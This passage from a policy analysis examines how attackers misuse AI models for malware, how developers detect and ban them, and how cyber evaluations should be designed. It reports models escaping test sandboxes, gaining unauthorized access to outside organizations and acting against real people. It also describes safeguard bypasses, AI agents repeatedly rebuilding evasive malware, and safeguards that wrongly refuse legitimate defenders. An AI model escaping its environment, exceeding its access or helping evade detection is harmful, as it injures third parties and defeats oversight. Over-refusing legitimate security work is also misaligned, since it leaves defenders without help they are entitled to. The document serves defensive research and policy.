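*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 67.3% had used Claude to develop malware, 64.7% to disguise files or information, and 54.9% to weaken a victim's defenses. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

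Attackers therefore used Claude mostly to prepare for attacks. In the second half of the year, however, activity in the category that includes malware development fell by 12%, and tasks that suggest an attacker is already inside a network became more common.

Anthropic gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on:

- how threatening the person appears to be
- how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted
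- how much damage they did or could have done.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Anthropic adds them instead. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that an account scores 80 out of 100 for threat, 90 for the model's contribution and 0 for damage, because nobody has found a victim. Multiplying gives zero, while averaging gives 57. The user clearly intends harm and has working malware, so Anthropic wants the case to remain visible. The disadvantage is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

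The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The share could have risen without any change in attackers' behavior if Anthropic got better at finding serious cases.

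The score also supports reviewing whole sessions. The group behind the largely AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100, although it used only 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. The group stood out because it had built a system in which an AI agent carried out successive steps by itself, which a list of techniques would not have revealed.

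Anthropic included only accounts whose activity it knew in enough detail to classify, so they do not represent all attackers, or even all those it caught. They are also a tiny fraction of the accounts Anthropic bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025 alone, for violations of every kind. The accounts also exclude anyone who got a working program through a few innocent-looking requests or used a different model. The share of all AI-using attackers who develop malware could therefore be well above or below 67.3%.

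### Ransomware for sale

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a seller in the UK had used Claude to develop ransomware and was offering it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, depending on the package. The seller claimed that the products were "for educational and research use only." Anthropic thinks the seller could not have written the encryption or fixed technical problems without the model.

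Anthropic banned the account and introduced new ways to detect customers who upload, modify or generate malware. Its records also showed the ransomware becoming more advanced over three stages of development, which an analyst with only the finished file could not have seen. But Anthropic names no victims and gives no sales figures, so it is unclear how much harm the ransomware did.

OpenAI's closest published cases are from the same year. *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that tried to develop password stealers and a program for controlling other people's computers. OpenAI connected them to Russian-speaking criminals because the users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. A second *Cyber Operation* (2025) case study covers Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with a campaign that the security company Trellix had already reported. The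 case studies listed in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams and influence campaigns, not malware.

OpenAI drew a calmer conclusion than Anthropic. Nimmo (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, says that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. The ransomware case is consistent with this. Claude apparently gave the seller something they could not have made alone, but it gave criminals as a group nothing new, since they have been able to make ransomware for decades.

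In February 2026, Google described the HONESTCUE malware and a service called Xanthorox. Xanthorox relied on commercial AI models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed, though criminals were marketing it as an independent model. Google says it disables the accounts and projects involved in such abuse.

### Open-weight models, stolen keys and resellers

The strongest objection to all these controls is that an attacker who loses access to Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini can go elsewhere.

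Open-weight models run on the attacker's own equipment, so the developer can't read the requests, close the account or notice a pattern. The developer can train the model to refuse, but anyone who has a copy can retrain it to comply.

The "deepseek_" filenames among Arctic Wolf's samples suggest that some malware authors use models from DeepSeek, which releases open-weight models. Arctic Wolf thinks the company's R1 model attracted inexperienced attackers because it was cheap, worked well in Chinese and could search the web.

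However, this doesn't show that the attackers ran the model themselves. Some samples still contained citation markers from DeepSeek's web search, which suggests that whoever made them used a hosted chatbot. If so, DeepSeek may have had records of the requests and could have banned the users. There is stronger evidence that attackers will use another company's service than that they have moved beyond any company's control.

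IBM's guess that a less advanced model wrote Slopoly is weaker evidence, because an advanced model can also produce mediocre code from careless instructions. IBM expects most attackers to use free, anonymous or self-hosted models, and those with more resources to use paid services or stolen keys.

Stolen keys let attackers use a legitimate customer's account. Anthropic found that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters had stolen AI access keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Checking the account owner's identity would not have helped, because the owner had done nothing wrong. A rule that keys expire after seven days could have cut the three weeks to one, unless the thieves could still steal the replacement.

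**Resellers** put another company between the attacker and the developer. Anthropic bans unauthorized resale, and OpenAI requires prior approval for services that give others direct access to its models. A reseller that ignores these rules can mix criminals' requests with those of ordinary customers, and banning its account would affect both groups.

### What hosted models still give investigators

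The controls still have some value. If the best hosted models are better at long, automated tasks, an attacker who has to switch to a weaker one will lose time or need more skill. GTG-20006 had the resources of a state and still ran its rebuild loop on hosted Claude models. Xanthorox's operators advertised independence from the large AI companies but depended on them.

This advantage applies mainly to difficult work. Many models can write a short script that lists a company's computers, so refusing to write one won't stop the attacker for long. GTG-20006 also managed without Anthropic's most capable models. As open-weight models improve, attackers will need hosted ones less. The controls are more likely to slow an attacker who wants agents to rebuild malware for months than one who wants a single program.

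The records may be useful for longer. GTG-20006's rebuild loop would have been much harder to discover on a private server. Because such records are valuable, developers also have a reason to investigate serious misuse before banning someone, as long as they don't leave victims unprotected while they watch.

### What a sensible policy would refuse

Refusing a defender by mistake can do more harm than refusing an attacker prevents. The attacker can immediately try another model or a stolen key, but the defender may be limited to tools their company has approved. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's security partners had legitimate work refused. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked by Claude and waiting a few days for approval as a verified user. Anthropic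 expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake.

How much a refusal helps depends on who usually makes that kind of request. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to explain what a suspicious file does, and ten of them are attackers. A classifier that blocks 80% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else will stop eight attackers and about 50 defenders. Now suppose 100 people ask for complete ransomware with a payment demand, and 90 of them are attackers. A classifier that blocks 80% of everybody will stop 72 attackers and only eight others.

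These numbers are invented, but they suggest different defaults for different tasks. Developers should normally help people analyze malware, understand an attack and write detections, without asking them to prove who they are. They should refuse to write complete ransomware for the public. For work between these extremes, such as building a harmful sample to test a security product, a developer can learn more from verifying the user and reviewing the account's history than from the request itself. OpenAI similarly applies stricter vetting and monitoring to more powerful or permissive models.

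Verification also has to be fast. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier in two days and for the next tier in two weeks, though demand is currently causing delays. If attackers can replace their malware within hours, a security team that applies during an attack will get its answer too late. Teams should apply before they need access, and developers should offer a faster route for emergencies.

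Small research groups also need a better route to access. Anthropic's second tier is for organizations, and the evidence Anthropic requests mostly suits testing companies and established security teams. A university group measuring how well antivirus products detect AI-written malware may have no client, testing accreditation or company security program. But it has no product to sell, and much of the evidence on this subject comes from security vendors, which do. Developers should therefore be especially reluctant to exclude the few researchers who can check that evidence.

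On their policy and access pages, the three companies don't report how often their safeguards wrongly block defenders or how long attackers typically use a model before being banned. Developers could publish both figures without helping attackers, perhaps separately for malware analysis, detection writing and authorized testing. A developer that reported only the number of accounts it had banned could look more effective by banning more accounts, including those of defenders who write detections.

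## What evaluations of AI models should measure

Developers decide how much to restrict a model partly by testing what it can do before they release it. In cybersecurity, most published tests measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. The intruder in the June 2026 case didn't need that skill, because they got in with stolen credentials and the AI-written script only had to work once. A model could therefore score poorly on these tests and still be very useful for making disposable malware.

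### What current tests cover

The narrowest tests are security puzzles. In the common "capture the flag" format, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

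Models have improved so quickly that these tasks are becoming too easy. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time in late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend and began to exceed what the tests could measure.

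Other tests are closer to real attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concentrates on exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control of other software. The UK institute also runs two cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both.

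| Test | Task | Result | Defenses in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Mythos 5.1 gained full control in 222 of 410 runs | Built-in memory protections |
| Firefox 147 | Exploit known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine | Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 trials | The browser's sandbox and some other protections were absent |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find and exploit flaws in open-source software, without hints | Mythos 5.1 earned the top score on 17 of about 830 targets | Fully patched software |
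| The Last Ones | Complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts | No active defenders or security tools |
| Cooling Tower | Attack a simulated industrial control system | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts | No active defenders or security tools |

Small differences between models on the ranges mean little. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 finished it in two. One extra success in ten runs could easily be luck. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which it reports is better at finding flaws.

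None of the tests in the table shows whether a company's security software would have caught the attack. Memory protections make a flaw harder to exploit, but they don't detect suspicious activity or alert an analyst. The UK AI Security Institute says its cyber ranges don't penalize models for setting off alerts, so a model can succeed with an attack that an EDR product would have stopped early. The Decoder reports that the institute is building harder tests with active defenses.

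The UK AI Security Institute has also run several models against a copy of its own systems, with the same detection systems as the originals. Every model found weaknesses worth fixing. This test is more realistic than an undefended range, but finding weaknesses in a network is a different task from keeping malware on it undetected. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's technology department (DSIT) and cybersecurity agency (NCSC), cautions that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of the real world.

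Anthropic ran its exploit tests with the safeguards off. The same model is available to the public under the name Claude Fable 5.1, which on most interfaces routes flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Because its classifiers consistently flagged the requests in these tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. But a request for an exploit is easier to recognize than an innocent-looking request like HONESTCUE's.

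Safeguards also change between releases. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests and that, according to Anthropic, its safeguards are just as strong. Whenever developers adjust the safeguards, they would need to repeat any test of what attackers can get past them.

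### Whether cheap malware in volume would cross a threshold

Developers compare test results with thresholds in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out when a model is dangerous enough to need stricter precautions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry group of AI developers, describes an emerging consensus on the core cyber thresholds. The definitions still differ:

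| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Published ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Tier 1 | Give meaningful technical help with attacks that use known techniques, while large operations still depend on people | Mythos 5.1 is in this tier |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Carry out operations entirely by itself, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access | Mythos 5.1 is getting closer |
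| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach it |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached it |

The OpenAI rating comes from the company's *Safety overview* (2026). According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the Gemini model had reached a lower alert threshold, which Google sets as an early warning.

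A model that helped APT36 produce mediocre variants every day would probably belong in Anthropic's Tier 1, since it would give real help with known techniques. But Mythos 5.1 is also in Tier 1 and can do far more, so the tier doesn't show whether a model makes replacing malware slightly easier or almost effortless. Tier 2 comes closer to describing a rebuild loop, because an attacker who keeps replacing detected malware is adapting to keep access. However, Tier 2 also requires complete autonomy and new offensive capabilities, and GTG-20006's operation wasn't completely autonomous, since its operators still chose the targets and refined the agents' instructions.

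Mediocre malware wouldn't meet either of OpenAI's conditions for a Critical rating. A password stealer that somebody installs by mistake doesn't need an unknown flaw or a new strategy. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, the level below Critical, so a model that can write such malware may already be rated High for other reasons.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves more room for counting disposable malware, because expected harm can add up over many small attacks. If a model led to 20,000 extra infections costing $5,000 each, the total would be $100 million. Google doesn't say whether many minor attacks could together count as severe, and the phrase "high impact cyber attacks" suggests that it means larger ones. This year Google added a lower level for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to cover harm that is significant but not severe. It has no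 such level for cyber risks but says it may add levels in other areas. Large volumes of disposable malware would be a good reason to add one for cyber risks.

Google's rules on releasing a model make it even less likely that cheap malware would lead to stricter precautions. The threshold is based on how much a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. If five developers offer models that write equally good malware, each can correctly say that its model adds little, even if the five together have made malware much cheaper.

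Developers could publish a measure, separate from the existing thresholds, of how much a model helps with ordinary malware, and use it to decide how closely to monitor accounts. Lowering the thresholds to catch every model that can write a malicious script would be a mistake, because nearly all capable models would cross them and the strict precautions meant for catastrophic attacks would hinder defenders.

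### Judging a model by what each stage of an attack costs

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, propose a measure that suits disposable malware better. The Google DeepMind researchers argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could sharply reduce the cost of the stages of an attack that used to require a lot of time, money or skill. They compare their method to measuring inflation, which economists do by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Their basket contains typical attacks:

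1. They chose seven types of attack, including malware and phishing, after studying more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.
2. For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most.
3. They propose testing how much a model reduces the cost of each bottleneck, compared with people and tools working without AI.
4. The results would go into a "cost differential score" for the model.

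To check which stages of an attack are bottlenecks, ten security experts at Google estimated the resources a colleague of median skill would need to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. On average, preparing malware and other tools would take 36% of the resources, more than any other stage. Installing them on the victim's systems would take only 3%.

These shares probably don't apply to a group like APT36. Rodriguez and colleagues selected attacks with exceptionally high impact, such as Stuxnet and NotPetya, which took far more development than a buggy password stealer. The estimates also include the cost of malware only once per attack, while an attacker who relies on disposable malware pays it again for every replacement.

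Suppose a campaign costs $10,000 plus $1,000 for each version of its malware, and a model cuts the cost of each version by 90%.

| Versions needed | Cost without the model | Cost with the model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $10,100 | 8% |
| 10 | $20,000 | $11,000 | 45% |
| 50 | $60,000 | $15,000 | 75% |

The model is equally good at writing malware in every row, but it saves the attacker much more when defenders force frequent replacements. An evaluation that measures the savings on a single program will therefore understate how much the model helps with disposable malware.

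Replacing detected malware takes more than writing new code. Agents can also check whether malware has been detected, as GTG-20006's did, but the work of getting the new version onto victims' computers may be harder to reduce, especially if defenders have removed the old one and the attacker has to break in again. Even if a model made writing code effortless, that work would remain.

The framework might also have revealed a gap in current testing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluations often overlooked evasion and persistence, meaning how an attacker avoids notice and stays on a computer. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now long out of date. It solved 40% of the challenges that involved avoiding detection but only about 6% of those that involved exploiting flaws, so a developer who tested only exploitation would have missed what the model did best. All four capability tests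 in Mythos 5.1's system card still concern finding or exploiting flaws.

### Which outcomes matter

An evaluation should compare a model with the tools criminals already have. Changing a file's hash already took almost no effort, so a model's ability to do it should not count, but the ability to replace a whole tool may count for a lot. If testers compared the model only with a person writing everything by hand, they would credit it with saving work that attackers stopped having to do years ago.

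Jailbreaks are methods of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic rates them partly by how much they let attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow, and partly by how much human effort it takes to turn them into an attack. It could use the same two criteria to evaluate the malware its models write.

Time matters as well as money, but the effect of replacing malware ten times faster depends on how long replacement took before. If detections take 24 hours to reach customers, cutting the replacement time from two weeks to about a day and a half raises the share of time the malware goes undetected from 7% to 42%. A tenfold cut from one hour would make little difference, because the malware already goes undetected most of the time. Developers should therefore report the replacement time with and without the model, not just the ratio.

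Evaluations should also test whether the gains hold up against behavioral detection. All seven scripts in Roedig and colleagues' experiment evaded the file scan, but the behavioral rules detected all of them, so a test that ended with the file scan would have recorded seven successes for the attacker instead of none. Testers would also need to count false alarms.

Novices and experts may gain in different ways. Anthropic thought the British ransomware seller couldn't have written the encryption without Claude, while GTG-20006's skilled operators mainly saved labor. An average success rate could hide this difference. Suppose 10% of novices and 90% of experts can produce working malware with existing tools, and a model raises these figures to 40% and 92%. In a test with equal numbers of each, the overall rate would rise from 50% to 66%, but nearly all of the gain would come from the novices.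 The experts might also finish in a tenth of the time, which a success rate wouldn't measure.

The rate at which malware gets past file scanners is a poor substitute for these measures. A program that does nothing would get past every scanner, and so would much broken malware. Even for working malware, a high evasion rate is weak evidence of AI's effect unless it is compared with the rate for new human-written files. Evasion rates have some use as one part of a larger test, but a developer that relied on them alone could report a high rate for a model that hardly helps attackers, or a low rate for a model that lets them replace caught malware in minutes.

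### Testing without supplying attackers

Testing whether a model can replace detected malware may produce working malware that security products miss. Vendors can add detections for those files, but a record of how the model evaded the products would be more dangerous, because an attacker could apply the same methods to other programs long after the files were useless.

Recent accidents show that models can also act outside the boundaries of a test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to three organizations. That same month, according to the UK AI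 Security Institute's *Incident Report*, agents in one of its routine tests took sustained action against real people and organizations. The institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled.

A similar accident during a malware test could infect a stranger's computer. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the newest Mythos model tries less often to leave its test environment. Testers still need barriers that hold when a model does try.

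These risks are worth taking only if the result could change a decision. It might, for example, lead a developer to monitor accounts more closely or give security vendors time to prepare. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open-weight models and the best models. It has since found that the gap is shorter, though it warns that open-weight models may take longer to match the most recent jumps in capability. A test of a hosted model could therefore give vendors a few months' notice of what attackers will be able to run on their own equipment.

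Anthropic's records of GTG-20006 may already show how long each rebuild took and how often it failed. If Anthropic published those figures as ranges, evaluators could learn more about real attackers than they would from a laboratory test, without anyone creating new malware. Developers should check such records before running tests, though the records can't replace testing entirely because they cover only the attackers Anthropic caught.

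If a developer still needs to run a test, it should limit the work to a few authorized people and keep it on systems with no route to the internet. Security vendors should agree to the test in advance and receive any sample that gets past their products before anyone publishes a result, so that each miss leads to a new detection. Because vendors want their products to do well, an independent tester or a government institute should run the test, or at least check the full results.

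The public needs only aggregate results, such as how much time and money a model saved, how much it helped novices, and what share of attempts complete security products stopped. Evaluators can withhold the samples, the requests that produced them and the changes that worked. Even aggregate results can be risky if they name the model, because criminals could use a public ranking to choose one. Evaluators could share the ranking privately with developers and governments.

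If developers publish only totals, outsiders can't check them, which is already a problem with Anthropic's account of the rebuild loop. An independent body with access to the full records could confirm the totals without releasing the details. Google aims to share evaluation results with governments when a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that its safeguards don't address. The ability to write disposable malware may never bring a model to that level, so developers would have to agree to share these results whether or not a model crosses a threshold.
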